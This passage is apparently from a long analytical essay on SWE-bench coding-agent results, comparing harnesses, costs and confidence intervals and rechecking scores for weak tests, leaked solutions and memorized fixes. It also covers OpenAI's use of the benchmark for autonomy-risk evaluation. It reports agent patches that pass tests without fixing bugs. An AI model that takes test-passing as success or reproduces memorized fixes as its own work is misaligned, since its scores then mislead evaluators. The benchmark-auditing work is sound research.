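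The two results are compatible because the models differ. A fixed sequence protects a model from its own bad decisions, so it helps less when the model makes fewer of them. Results on Lite hint at this. When the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o, SWE-agent solved 14 more tasks, while the more structured Moatless solved only six more. Two pairs of single runs are too few to settle the question.

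With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 96 tasks and SWE-agent solved 55. This shows that a harness can do well without letting the model choose its own steps. It doesn't show that SWE-agent scored lower because its model did choose them, since Agentless also wrote 40 patches for each task and tested them before submitting one. An agent could do the same over several runs. MentatBot, which Martinez and Franch classify as an agent working within a planned sequence, scored higher than Agentless with a model from the same family.

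Results across the wider leaderboard don't clearly favor pipelines or agents. On Lite, Martinez and Franch found a median of 27.3% for fixed pipelines without agents and 24.8% for single agents that choose their own steps, with no significant difference between designs. On Verified, the pipelines scored significantly lower, but many of the agents there used newer models.

Xia's team removed the Lite tasks they considered flawed and sorted the remaining 249 by what the issue contained. When the issue included code that triggered the bug, other systems tended to do worse than their own average, while Agentless continued to do well. The team credits Agentless's reproduction tests, which can reuse the user's example.

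Agentless performed about as well as the leading closed agents when the issue described where the bug was, or included an error trace or a searchable keyword. When the issue gave no such clue, the closed agents did better. Xia's team attributes this to the agents' more elaborate search tools, which is plausible. An agent that opens the wrong file can look for another, whereas Agentless commits to three files at the start, and in 55 of the 300 tasks those three did not include everything that needed changing. But several of the closed systems used undisclosed models, so a stronger model may be part of the reason.

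## How large the gains were, and how much survives rechecking

GPT-4 Turbo solved 8 of the 300 Lite tasks with the retrieval baseline and 85 with CodeR, or 10.6 times as many. That multiple is uncertain because the baseline had only eight successes. Both scores also include some patches that turned out to be wrong, and some of the issues had the answer in their text.

### The matched comparisons

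Each row of this table compares two harnesses running the same model on the same tasks. The counts come from Yang and colleagues, *Agentless*, and the leaderboards that Yu and colleagues reproduced.

| Model and task set | Lower score | Higher score | Multiple | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, Lite | Retrieval baseline, 8 | Plain shell with a demonstration, 33 | 4.1 | 1.9 to 8.8 |
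| GPT-4 Turbo, Lite | Retrieval baseline, 8 | SWE-agent, 54 | 6.75 | 3.3 to 13.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Lite | Retrieval baseline, 8 | CodeR, 85 | 10.6 | 5.2 to 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Full | Retrieval baseline, 30 (1.31%) | SWE-agent, 286 (12.47%) | 9.5 | 6.6 to 13.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Verified | Retrieval baseline, 14 | SWE-agent, 112 | 8.0 | 4.7 to 13.8 |
| GPT-4o, Lite | SWE-agent, 55 | Agentless, 96 | 1.75 | 1.3 to 2.3 |
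| GPT-4o, Lite | SWE-agent, 55 | MentatBot, 114 | 2.1 | 1.6 to 2.7 |
| GPT-4o, Verified | SWE-agent, 116 | Agentless, 194 | 1.67 | 1.4 to 2.0 |

All the GPT-4 Turbo scores are for `gpt-4-1106-preview`. The table leaves out AutoCodeRover's result of 57 Lite tasks solved, 7.1 times the baseline, because AutoCodeRover used the January 2024 snapshot. SWE-agent and Agentless both used the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. MentatBot's entry doesn't date its model, but it appeared in June 2024, before OpenAI released the later GPT-4o snapshots.

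The leaderboards have no retrieval score for GPT-4o, so its comparisons start from SWE-agent and their multiples cannot be compared with 10.6. The closest equivalent for GPT-4 Turbo is the step from SWE-agent to CodeR, a multiple of 1.57.

### A multiple that rests on eight successes

Suppose two harnesses solve a and b tasks out of n. If the results are independent, the standard error of the logarithm of the multiple is about

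√(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/n).

The standard error of the log ratio is 0.361 for scores of 8 and 85 out of 300. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.707, in each direction. Since e^0.707 is 2.03, dividing and multiplying the ratio of 10.6 by 2.03 gives the interval of 5.2 to 21.5. The baseline's eight successes account for about 94% of the variance, so a more precise score for CodeR would hardly narrow the interval.

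The results aren't independent, since both harnesses attempted the same tasks, but this makes little difference here. Even if CodeR solved all eight tasks that the baseline solved, the interval would shrink only to between 5.5 and 20.5. On Full, where the baseline solved 30 tasks, the interval for SWE-agent is narrower, at 6.6 to 13.8. A gain of at least fivefold over a single call with retrieved files is therefore well supported.

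These intervals show how much the multiple might change with a different sample of similar tasks, but not whether the baseline was reasonable. With a better patch format, the baseline might have solved about 27 tasks, and CodeR's 85 would be only 3.1 times as many.

### Points, multiples and log-odds

The size of each step on Lite depends on how one measures it:

| Step with GPT-4 Turbo | Tasks gained | Percentage points | Multiple | Log-odds |
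|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval baseline to plain shell with a demonstration | 25 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 1.51 |
| Plain shell to SWE-agent | 21 | 7.0 | 1.64 | 0.57 |
| SWE-agent to CodeR | 31 | 10.3 | 1.57 | 0.59 |
| Whole rise | 77 | 25.7 | 10.6 | 2.67 |

The last step added the most solved tasks but raised the score by the smallest multiple. Doubling a score of 8 tasks takes eight more fixes, while doubling a score of 54 takes 54 more. A low starting score also leaves more room for a large multiple. A score of 2.67% could in principle rise about 37-fold before reaching 100%, but a score of 18% could rise at most about 5.6-fold.

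Log-odds reduce this distortion. The odds of success are the number of solved tasks divided by the number of unsolved ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the resolve rate. The baseline's odds are 8 to 292, which gives −3.60, and CodeR's are 85 to 215, which gives −0.93. On this scale, going from 10% to 20% is as large a step as going from 80% to 90%, because the first doubles the successes and the second halves the failures. A gain of 0.59, the step from SWE-agent to CodeR, would raise a score of 2.67% to 4.7%, a multiple of 1.8. It would raise 50% to 64%, a multiple of only 1.3.

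Log-odds are also the most consistent measure across task sets. The gain from the retrieval baseline to SWE-agent is 2.08 on Lite, 2.30 on Verified and 2.37 on Full. In percentage points, the same gain ranges from 11.2 on Full to 19.6 on Verified. GPT-4o's rise from 55 to 114 tasks is a log-odds gain of 1.00, which is larger than the gain from SWE-agent to CodeR.

For someone who has to fix the bugs, the number of issues left unsolved may be a more useful measure. CodeR left 215 of the 300 issues unsolved, 26% fewer than the baseline's 292.

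### What the gains cost

The harnesses that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score also cost far more to run than a single call. With GPT-4o, some later harnesses scored higher than SWE-agent for much less money. These are the costs on Lite, with failed attempts included in the cost per fix:

| Harness and model | Cost per task | Tasks solved | Cost per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval baseline, GPT-4 Turbo | $0.13 | 8 | $4.88 |
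| SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo | $2.51 | 54 | $13.94 |
| CodeR, GPT-4 Turbo | $3.09 | 85 | $10.91 |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4o | $2.53 | 55 | $13.80 |
| SIMA, GPT-4o | $0.82 | 83 | $2.96 |
| Agentless, GPT-4o | $0.70 | 96 | $2.19 |
| Moatless, GPT-4o | $0.14 | 74 | $0.57 |

CodeR's cost comes from its developers. *Agentless* lists it as $3.34 per task, which would make each fix $11.79.

SWE-agent cost $2.38 more per task than the baseline and produced 46 more fixes, or about $15.50 for each additional fix. Going from SWE-agent to CodeR cost $5.60 to $8 per additional fix, depending on which figure for CodeR is right. For the price of one SWE-agent run, the baseline could have attempted each task 19 times. The published comparisons don't show how many tasks those attempts would have solved, so some of SWE-agent's advantage may come from its larger budget.

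Spending can't explain the whole rise, however. Moatless solved 74 tasks for about the same price per task as the baseline, which solved eight. Moatless used a different model, GPT-4o, whose tokens cost about half as much, so it could use more of them. But the same change of model had added only one task in SWE-agent. Agentless solved 41 more tasks than SWE-agent with the same GPT-4o snapshot and spent about a quarter as much.

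### What OpenAI concluded about risk evaluations

Under its Preparedness Framework, the policy for testing its models for catastrophic risks, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests of whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for acting autonomously. In August 2024, OpenAI concluded from GPT-4's range of 2.7% to 28.3% on Lite that a risk assessment has to consider what outsiders might later add to a model. Evaluators should therefore repeat their tests before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any significant change.

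The two scores belong to the retrieval baseline and CodeR. The leaderboard labels both entries `gpt-4-1106-preview`, so the difference between them does not come from a change of model.

It is less clear how much of the range developed after an evaluator could have tested the model. The AutoCodeRover paper by Zhang and colleagues reproduces a leaderboard snapshot that dates both GPT-4 Turbo's retrieval score and its SWE-agent score on Full to 2 April 2024, so anyone consulting the leaderboard that day would have seen both. Over about the next two months, the table's best Lite score for this version of the model rose from 18.0% to 28.3%, a factor of 1.57.

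When the model came out in November 2023, the retrieval baseline was the published method for SWE-bench. An evaluator who used it then would have greatly understated what the model could do seven months later. A careful evaluator could have tried a plain shell with a demonstration, which later scored 11%, but CodeR's score is 2.6 times that.

GPT-4o provides a second test, because SWE-agent was already public when the model came out in May 2024. By the end of June, MentatBot had doubled the score that GPT-4o got with SWE-agent. SWE-agent may not have suited GPT-4o, but an evaluator who relied on it would still have measured only half the score that the model soon reached.

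OpenAI's conclusion therefore holds even with the smaller multiples of 1.6 to 2.1. The tenfold range is a poor guide to how much improvement to allow for, because it depends heavily on a weak baseline and can't apply to a model that already scores above 10%. These gains are also all in bug fixing, and better file searches and patch formats may do little for other tasks. OpenAI said that SWE-bench covers only a narrow part of the autonomy risk it wanted to measure.

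### A doubling that came from the tasks

In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-4o scored 16% on Full and 33.2% on Verified. That is a 2.1-fold increase, the same as from SWE-agent to MentatBot, but OpenAI used Agentless both times, so the increase came from changing the tasks rather than from a better harness.

Verified has a smaller share of long tasks, but that explains little of the increase. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that 22.2% of the original tasks would take an experienced developer more than an hour, compared with 9% (45 of 500) in Verified. If Agentless solved none of the long tasks, its 16% on Full would mean it solved 20.6% of the shorter ones, and it would score 18.7% on a set with 91% shorter tasks. The smaller share of long tasks can thus account for at most 2.7 of the 17.2 points, though the mix among the shorter tasks may have changed too.

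Removing impossible tasks can explain much more. If unfair tests or missing information made half the tasks in Full unsolvable, dropping those tasks would double the score without any change in the system's ability. OpenAI's screening removed more than half, though it probably discarded some solvable tasks too.

OpenAI ran each harness only once, with documented or default settings, so the exact scores are uncertain. The October version of Agentless later reached 38.8% on Verified with the same GPT-4o snapshot, a 5.6-point increase that reflects a change of harness.

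### Stronger tests and a filtered task set

A patch can pass the hidden tests without fixing the bug. In one task from seaborn, a plotting library, a function for fitting curves had to handle missing data. The original test covered only the case where both inputs had missing values. One agent's patch passed that test but still produced an error when only one input had missing values.

Yu and colleagues looked for such gaps in the tests with UTBoost, which has GPT-4o write additional tests and runs them on the developers' fix and on each patch that passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were inadequate. They found inadequate tests in 23 Lite tasks. Agents had submitted 599 patches that passed the original tests for those tasks, and 170 of these patches failed the new tests.

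The team also found errors in how the grader read test results. One Django test printed its name and its result on separate lines, and the grader recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Correcting such errors exposed 64 wrong passes in Lite, some of which the new tests had also caught.

*Agentless* took a different approach and filtered the tasks. Xia's team removed issues that contained the exact patch, suggested a misleading solution or lacked necessary information, which left 249. The table shows how both checks changed the number of solved tasks:

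| Harness and model | Original, of 300 | After UTBoost, of 300 | Filtered tasks, of 249 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval baseline, GPT-4 Turbo | 8 (2.67%) | 7 (2.33%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo | 54 (18.00%) | 52 (17.33%) | 42 (16.9%) |
| CodeR, GPT-4 Turbo | 85 (28.33%) | 80 (26.67%) | 71 (28.5%) |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4o | 55 (18.33%) | 51 (17.00%) | 45 (18.1%) |
| Agentless, GPT-4o | 96 (32.00%) | 91 (30.33%) | 84 (33.7%) |
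| MentatBot, GPT-4o | 114 (38.00%) | not included | 96 (38.6%) |

CodeR's score rises to 11.4 times the baseline's with UTBoost and 14.2 times on the filtered tasks, but this is not evidence of a larger gain, because the baseline now has only seven and five successes, respectively. With five, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 6 to 35. The comparison with SWE-agent is more informative. CodeR's score was originally 1.57 times SWE-agent's, and the ratio is 1.54 with UTBoost and 1.69 on the filtered tasks. With GPT-4o, Agentless's score stays between 1.75 and 1.9 times SWE-agent's.

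The filter removed both unusually easy and unusually hard tasks, which helps explain why the scores barely moved. CodeR had solved 14 of the 51 tasks removed, or 27%, close to its overall rate.

UTBoost probably missed many wrong patches, since it could reject only those that failed a test GPT-4o wrote. Building on its findings, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that weak tests overstate agents' performance by just 1.6% on Lite and 2.3% on Verified. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes stronger tests for Verified that rejected far more patches, 2,184 of the 11,041 passing ones from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

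### Reading the patches by hand

People who read the patches also rejected more of them than UTBoost did. Zhang and colleagues examined AutoCodeRover's patches for the 78 Lite tasks it had solved in at least one of three runs. At least two of them checked each patch, and they accepted it only if it behaved the same way as the developers' fix. They judged that 51 of the 78 tasks (65.4%) had a correct patch.

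Nearly all the wrong patches edited the same methods as the developers had, so they might still have shown a developer where to look. Some followed a preliminary fix suggested in the issue that the developers had not used. Others fixed only the case the user mentioned, while the developers also fixed similar cases. If the same share of patches were correct in AutoCodeRover's single run, its count of solved tasks would fall from 57 to about 37, or 12%.

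A more severe check came from Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, who reviewed SWE-agent's results on Full with GPT-4 Turbo. The leaderboard listed 286 solved tasks, but they could confirm from the logs that all tests had passed for only 251. They sorted those patches as follows:

| Judgment | Patches |
|---|---|
| The issue or its comments contained the solution | 82 |
| Incorrect fix | 32 |
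| Incomplete fix | 37 |
| Changed different files or functions from the developers' fix | 9 |
| Correct, but different from the developers' fix | 76 |
| Correct and more thorough than the developers' fix | 15 |

Only the last two groups, 91 patches, counted as genuine successes, which lowers SWE-agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. The paper also gives a corrected score of 5.49%, or 126 tasks. This is the result of subtracting the 160 suspicious patches from the original 286 rather than from the confirmed 251, so it counts 35 unconfirmed patches as correct, while the lower score counts them as failures.

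Some of the individual judgments are also doubtful. The paper's example of an incorrect fix comes from a Django task that asked for a way to go through a set in reverse order. The developers reversed the dictionary that stored the items, while the model reversed the dictionary's keys. Aleithan and colleagues say the results are entirely different. But reversing a Python dictionary goes through its keys in reverse, so the two patches appear to do the same thing. More generally, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a human patch may contain unrelated changes or be only one of several acceptable designs. A reviewer who uses it as the standard may reject valid alternatives.

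The estimates of how many passing patches are wrong vary widely, even without counting leaked solutions:

| Check | Patches examined | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, new tests | SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo, Lite | 2 of 54 (4%) |
| Aleithan and colleagues, by hand | SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo, Lite | 8 of 54 (15%) |
| Aleithan and colleagues, by hand | SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo, Full | 78 of 251 (31%) |
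| Zhang and colleagues, by hand | AutoCodeRover, best of three runs, Lite | 27 of 78 (35%) |
| *SWE-ABS*, new tests | Top 30 agents, Verified | 2,184 of 11,041 (20%) |

If wrong patches make up the same share of every harness's successes, removing them reduces the gain in points but leaves the multiples unchanged. With a fifth of passing patches removed, CodeR's gain over the baseline would be 20.5 points instead of 25.7.

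The multiples would fall if the newer harnesses produced a larger share of wrong patches. They might, because a harness that runs tests and retries may end up with a patch that passes the tests but doesn't fix the bug. Among patches made with GPT-4 Turbo, UTBoost rejected 5.9% of CodeR's successes and 3.7% of SWE-agent's. Among those made with GPT-4o, it rejected 5.2% of Agentless's and 7.3% of SWE-agent's. The differences amount to a few patches and show no clear pattern.

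Aleithan and colleagues did not review the retrieval baseline's 30 successes on Full in the same way, so their work supports only a cautious lower estimate of the multiple, not a corrected figure. Even if all 30 were correct and none had a leaked solution, SWE-agent's 91 confirmed fixes would be three times as many.

### Solutions in the issue text

Leaked solutions are a different problem from wrong patches. A model that copies a correct fix from an issue still resolves it with a patch that a user would want. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that the leak changes the task if the benchmark is meant to measure how well a system works out fixes from ordinary bug reports.

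Xia's team found that 4.3% of Lite issues (13 tasks) contained the exact patch, and another 9.7% described every step of the solution in words. Aleithan and colleagues found that the issue leaked the solution in 18 of SWE-agent's 54 successes on Lite. When they excluded these and the wrong patches, its score fell from 18% to 9.33%. On Verified, 37 of its 112 successes had leaks, and the same exclusions lowered its score from 22.4% to 10.0%. OpenAI's screening for Verified would not have removed an issue for giving away the solution.

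These corrected scores are probably too low. Aleithan and colleagues removed leaked tasks from the successes but kept the original total, in effect counting every leaked task as a failure. A fairer calculation would drop all leaked tasks, solved or not, from both numbers, as *Agentless* did with its exact-patch leaks. Aleithan and colleagues also counted solutions that appeared only in an issue's comments as leaks, assuming that models receive those comments. But OpenAI describes the standard setup as giving agents only the main text of the issue, in which case a fix posted in a later comment could not have helped.

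Leaks could still inflate the gains from better harnesses. So few of the baseline's patches could be applied to the code that it would often have failed even with the answer in the prompt, whereas an agent that could copy the answer into the right file would pass. This effect seems to have been small for exact patches, since SWE-agent and CodeR scored about as well after the tasks containing them were filtered out. However, the filter kept issues that described the solution in words, and *Agentless* reports that all the leading systems it examined did better on those.

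### Memorized fixes

The models may also have seen the developers' fixes in training, since the 12 projects are public. Aleithan and colleagues found that more than 94% of the SWE-bench issues are older than the models' training cutoffs. Whatever a frozen model memorized stays the same in every harness, but one harness may bring out more of it than another. Agentless may bring out more because it has the model pick files by name alone, and because generating 40 patches gives the model more chances to reproduce a memorized fix than generating one.

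OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how much recall can depend on the prompt. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three newer models about each task in Verified, varying its approach over up to 15 turns. Given a short phrase from one Django issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the developers' fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from an astropy fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of an issue and the new code when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI did not test GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o this way, so the results don't show how much those models had memorized.

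If SWE-agent mainly helped GPT-4 Turbo use memorized training data, its gain should have been larger on older issues, which had been public for longer. In Yang and colleagues' results by year, SWE-agent beat the baseline by 16 points on Lite issues from before 2020 and by 20 points on those from 2023. The baseline solved one task in each group. This comparison gives no sign of memorization, but it is a weak test because many of the 2023 issues were probably also in the training data.

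Aleithan and colleagues tested models on issues from November 2023 to August 2024, after the models' training cutoffs. GPT-4 Turbo solved 0.73% with the retrieval baseline and 0.55% with SWE-agent, which is consistent with four and three of 548 tasks. With a ninefold gain over the baseline, SWE-agent would have solved more than 30, so this result conflicts with those from the original benchmark.

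Memorization could explain the conflict if SWE-agent had relied on it much more than the baseline did. It is also possible that few of the new tasks were solvable. AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o scored 18.83% on Full but only 3.83% on the new tasks. If unclear issues or overly strict tests left only a few easy tasks solvable, two very different harnesses would solve about the same number. The researchers filtered out leaked solutions, but they don't describe checking for impossible tasks, as OpenAI did for Verified.

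Agentless had a smaller lead over SWE-agent on a larger set of recent issues. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, all created since January 2024. GPT-4o solved 10.00% with SWE-agent, 7.00% with OpenHands and 11.67% with Agentless. Agentless therefore solved 1.17 times as many as SWE-agent, compared with 1.75 times as many on Lite.

This is a reason to doubt that the full advantage carries over to other projects, but it still might. The percentages are consistent with the benchmark's 300-task subset, and with that many tasks the 95% interval for a multiple of 1.17 runs from about 0.7 to 1.85. Agentless also depends on running each project's tests to choose a patch, so its score partly reflects how completely the researchers set it up for the new projects.

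*SWE-bench Goes Live!* also reports that the same harness and model consistently did worse on the new tasks than on SWE-bench. The researchers suggest that existing systems may be overfitted to the older benchmark. The new set is much more varied, so differences between the projects could also contribute.

### Harnesses tuned on the test tasks

A developer who repeatedly adjusts a harness and checks its score on Lite may end up with settings that suit those 300 tasks better than others. SWE-agent's developers avoided this by choosing their settings on a separate development set. Xia's team compared versions of Agentless on Lite itself, and the best version also produced the main result. Some versions' scores differed by only a few tasks, so part of the reported score may be luck.

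With GPT-4o, Agentless scored 1.75 times as high as SWE-agent on Lite and 1.67 times as high on Verified, so there is little sign of overfitting to Lite. Verified isn't a fully independent test, because both sets come from the same 12 projects and may share some tasks. CodeR's weighting of its two rankings doesn't look tuned to Lite either, since a different weight would have put the right function in the top five more often.

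### Why OpenAI stopped using Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

It examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

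- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the developers' solution that a correct fix need not have. One pylint task can be solved only by a patch that includes a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue doesn't mention.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that the issue did not describe. The developers of SymPy had fixed three bugs in one set of changes, for example, and the benchmark's issue described only one of them.
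- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of Verified, are faulty. If none of them could be solved from the issue alone, the highest fair score would be about 84%, roughly three points above the 80.9% that models had already reached.

OpenAI's other reason was memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new Django option, `edit_only`, which was not clearly specified in the issue. The model's reasoning included the detail that the option had been added around Django 4.1. OpenAI concluded that further gains on Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorization using the same questioning, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

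These problems affect comparisons between new models more than they affect the earlier gains with GPT-4o. One model's training data may contain more of the benchmark than another's, but two harnesses running the same snapshot use a model with the same training data. The faulty tasks also matter less at lower scores. If neither SWE-agent nor Agentless solved any of the 82 faulty tasks with GPT-4o, removing them would raise SWE-agent from 23.2% to 27.8% and Agentless from 38.8% to 46.4%. Agentless would still have solved 1.67 times as many tasks as SWE-agent.

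## October 2024 onward: why GPT-4o's public scores stopped rising

On 28 October 2024, a new version of Agentless solved 194 of the 500 Verified tasks (38.8%) with GPT-4o. No later public result that clearly used GPT-4o alone has beaten it. Researchers did find ways to raise GPT-4o's scores on Lite, but by then the teams behind the main harnesses were moving to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The record may therefore be well below the best score GPT-4o could have reached.

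### The GPT-4o record on Verified

These are Verified results from 2024 for harnesses that used GPT-4o as their only model:

| Harness | Tasks solved, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Agentless, October version | 194 (38.8%) |
| AutoCodeRover v2 | 192 (38.4%) |
| Agentless, in OpenAI's August test | 166 (33.2%) |
| MASAI | 163 (32.6%) |
| AI/Run, October version | 135 (27.0%) |
| AI/Run, August version | 120 (24.0%) |
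| SWE-agent | 116 (23.2%) |

MASAI divides the work among five agents, and AI/Run comes from the software company EPAM. *SWE-Dev* (2025) lists the top two scores under the same snapshot, `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`.

Later records of the leaderboard show no higher score for GPT-4o alone. Martinez and Franch, who collected entries until July 2025, found seven that used only GPT-4o, the best of which scored 38.8%. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) lists the scores of 107 systems submitted up to December 2025. The last one with GPT-4o as the only model in its name is the Agentless entry of 28 October 2024.

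Tests outside the leaderboard also gave lower scores. *Multi-SWE-bench* (April 2025) tested GPT-4o on Python tasks in three harnesses and reported 36.2% in a version of Agentless and 25.6% and 18.8% in the other two. Princeton's HAL team, which reruns agents itself, lists 29.8% on its SWE-bench page, though for the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. *Satori-SWE* (2025) lists only 28.8% for AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o, which conflicts with the table above, but its highest figure for the model is again 38.8%.

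Dozens of the systems in Johnson and Helm's list have no model label, and one of them could have achieved a higher score with GPT-4o. ByteDance's MarsCode Agent, one of these unlabeled systems, solved 250 Verified tasks in November 2024. Its Lite score equals the best Lite score for GPT-4o alone, so it may have used GPT-4o on Verified too, with or without other models.

The existing labels can also be wrong. Martinez and Franch list two Verified entries as using only GPT-4o mini, with a median score of 58.9%. That score is hard to believe, because GPT-4o mini is smaller and cheaper than GPT-4o and did much worse when researchers ran both in the same harness.

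The GPT-4 Turbo record on Lite is less certain. CodeR's 85 tasks are the best result for which the sources agree on the model, but two higher-scoring agents might also have used GPT-4 Turbo. *Diversity Empowers Intelligence* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lists Alibaba's Lingma Agent at 33.0%, or 99 tasks, with `gpt-4-1106-preview`, the snapshot that CodeR used. Martinez and Franch list a 33% entry, probably the same one, under GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet together. They also list Gru, which solved 146 Lite tasks (48.67%) in late 2024, under "GPT-4" without saying which version.

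### Tree search with GPT-4o

An ordinary agent continues from wherever its last step left it, even if that step was a mistake. Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Search*, modified Moatless so that it could return to an earlier state of the code and try something else. The harness repeats these steps up to 100 times for each issue:

1. It chooses a state to continue from.
2. The model takes one action there, such as searching, planning, editing or running tests.
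3. A second agent reads everything that led to this point, estimates how promising it is and explains why.
4. If the harness later returns to the earlier state, the model receives that explanation before trying again.

To choose where to continue, the harness gives each possible action the score

V + C × √(ln N / n) + α × e^(−β(d − 1)) − γ × √d

and takes the highest. V is the second agent's estimate, N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of times the harness has tried this action there, and d is the number of steps from the start. C, α, β and γ are constants. The second term favors actions that the harness has rarely tried. The third encourages it to try many approaches near the start, and the last discourages very long paths.

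Without the written explanations, the model tended to repeat nearly the same actions. In one SymPy task, run with the open model Qwen2.5, the agent stopped after its tests passed. The second agent gave the result a low score because the tests had missed some cases. On the next try, the model wrote tests for those cases and corrected the fix when they failed.

The harness finishes with up to five complete patches. Several copies of the model write arguments for different patches, and another copy selects one, all without access to the hidden tests.

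With GPT-4o on Lite, the modified Moatless solved 77 tasks (25.7%) without the search and 93 (31.0%) with it. Antoniades and colleagues also tested four other models, and all of them improved, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They report GPT-4o's relative gain as 17%, but they seem to have divided by the higher score. Dividing by the starting score gives 21%.

SWE-Search therefore raised GPT-4o's score without a perfect selector, one that always picks a passing patch if there is one. Such a selector would have added only nine tasks, for a total of 102 (34.0%). The larger problem was that the search rarely produced a passing patch for the tasks it failed to solve. Agentless produced at least one for 126 tasks, though it generated 40 patches per task, compared with up to five for SWE-Search.

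The gain also started from a fairly low base. SWE-Search solved 93 tasks, close to Agentless's 96 but well below the 114 that MentatBot had solved in June. The published comparisons don't include the same search added to one of the stronger harnesses.

Even so, the other four models, all with lower scores, solved 33 issues between them that GPT-4o did not.

### Committees and repeated runs

Zhang, Yao and colleagues left the existing harnesses unchanged and added a reviewer, GPT-4o, to choose among their patches. The reviewer receives the issue, the relevant code, and the code before and after each patch. Without running any tests, it explains the issue, the surrounding code, the location of the change and the fix itself, checks for conflicts with other code, and scores the patch from 1 to 10. It does this ten times per patch and selects the patch with the best average.

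They tried this on Lite with ten different systems and with ten runs each of three open harnesses:

| Source of the ten patches | Average score | Reviewer's choice | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different systems | 26.6% | 35.7% | 54.3% |
| Ten runs of Agentless | 20.4% | 26.0% | 34.7% |
| Ten runs of Aider | 21.7% | 24.7% | 38.0% |
| Ten runs of Moatless | 15.9% | 26.3% | 35.3% |

The reviewer always did better than a random choice, but most of the possible gain required a perfect selector. Agentless solved 78 tasks with ten runs and a reviewer, compared with 82 in its leaderboard entry at the time. Repeating runs and reading the patches therefore did not replace running tests on them.

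Ten different systems gave the reviewer much more to choose from. Together they solved 163 tasks, while the best one solved about 92 alone. The reviewer's choices solved 107. With four open systems, its choices solved 103, compared with 82 for the best of the four.

These committee scores also reflect models other than GPT-4o. CodeR's patches came from GPT-4 Turbo, Aider had also used Claude 3 Opus, and the OpenDevin entry's file name includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smaller committee's 34.3% is evidence that combining systems helps, but part of the gain could come from combining models.

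One committee scored 55.0% on Lite with GPT-4o as its listed model, but it used GPT-4o only to review patches from two commercial systems. Those systems had already scored 50.6% and 43.0%, one using a specially trained OpenAI model and the other a mixture of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anyone searching the leaderboard for "GPT-4o" could easily mistake the committee's 55.0% for the model's record.

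### What correct locations would add

A harness can also fail because it searches the wrong part of the code. *Beyond Localization* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much three systems would gain on Lite from knowing where the developers had made their fix. The researchers added the files and line numbers from the developers' patch to the locations each system had found, without revealing the new code.

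The main experiment used DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, rather than GPT-4o. The systems were Agentless; KGCompass, which maps how parts of a project relate; and ExpeRepair, which keeps a memory of past repairs.

| System | Own locations | Correct locations added | Best of ten patches, with correct locations and a perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 84 (28.0%) | 121 (40.3%) | 153 (51.0%) |
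| KGCompass | 88 (29.3%) | 129 (43.0%) | 169 (56.3%) |
| ExpeRepair | 98 (32.7%) | 117 (39.0%) | 146 (48.7%) |

Given the correct locations, the three systems each solved between 19 and 41 more tasks, so better searching could still raise scores. But even with those locations, all three failed on more than half of the issues. Agentless solved 46 new tasks but failed nine it had solved before. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Agentless improved from 74 tasks to 109, and KGCompass from 55 to 126.

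Sampling more patches helped at first, but going from five to ten added less than two percentage points in each system, even with a perfect selector. A set of ten contained fewer than two distinct kinds of fix on average, so most of the extra patches repeated a kind of fix that the model had already tried.

The way a harness presents the code also affects how many tasks the model solves, so these totals are not limits of DeepSeek-V3. When Zhao and colleagues gave all three systems the same prompt format and the correct locations, each solved 153 tasks. That was 32 more than Agentless solved with the correct locations in its own format.

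GPT-4o may well behave similarly, since its Agentless score on Verified is close to DeepSeek-V3's. *Satori-SWE* lists 38.8% for GPT-4o and 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. If GPT-4o gained as much from correct locations as the other two models did in Agentless, it would solve about 35 more Lite tasks. This is only a guess, because Agentless started from a higher score with GPT-4o.

### An audit of 254 submissions

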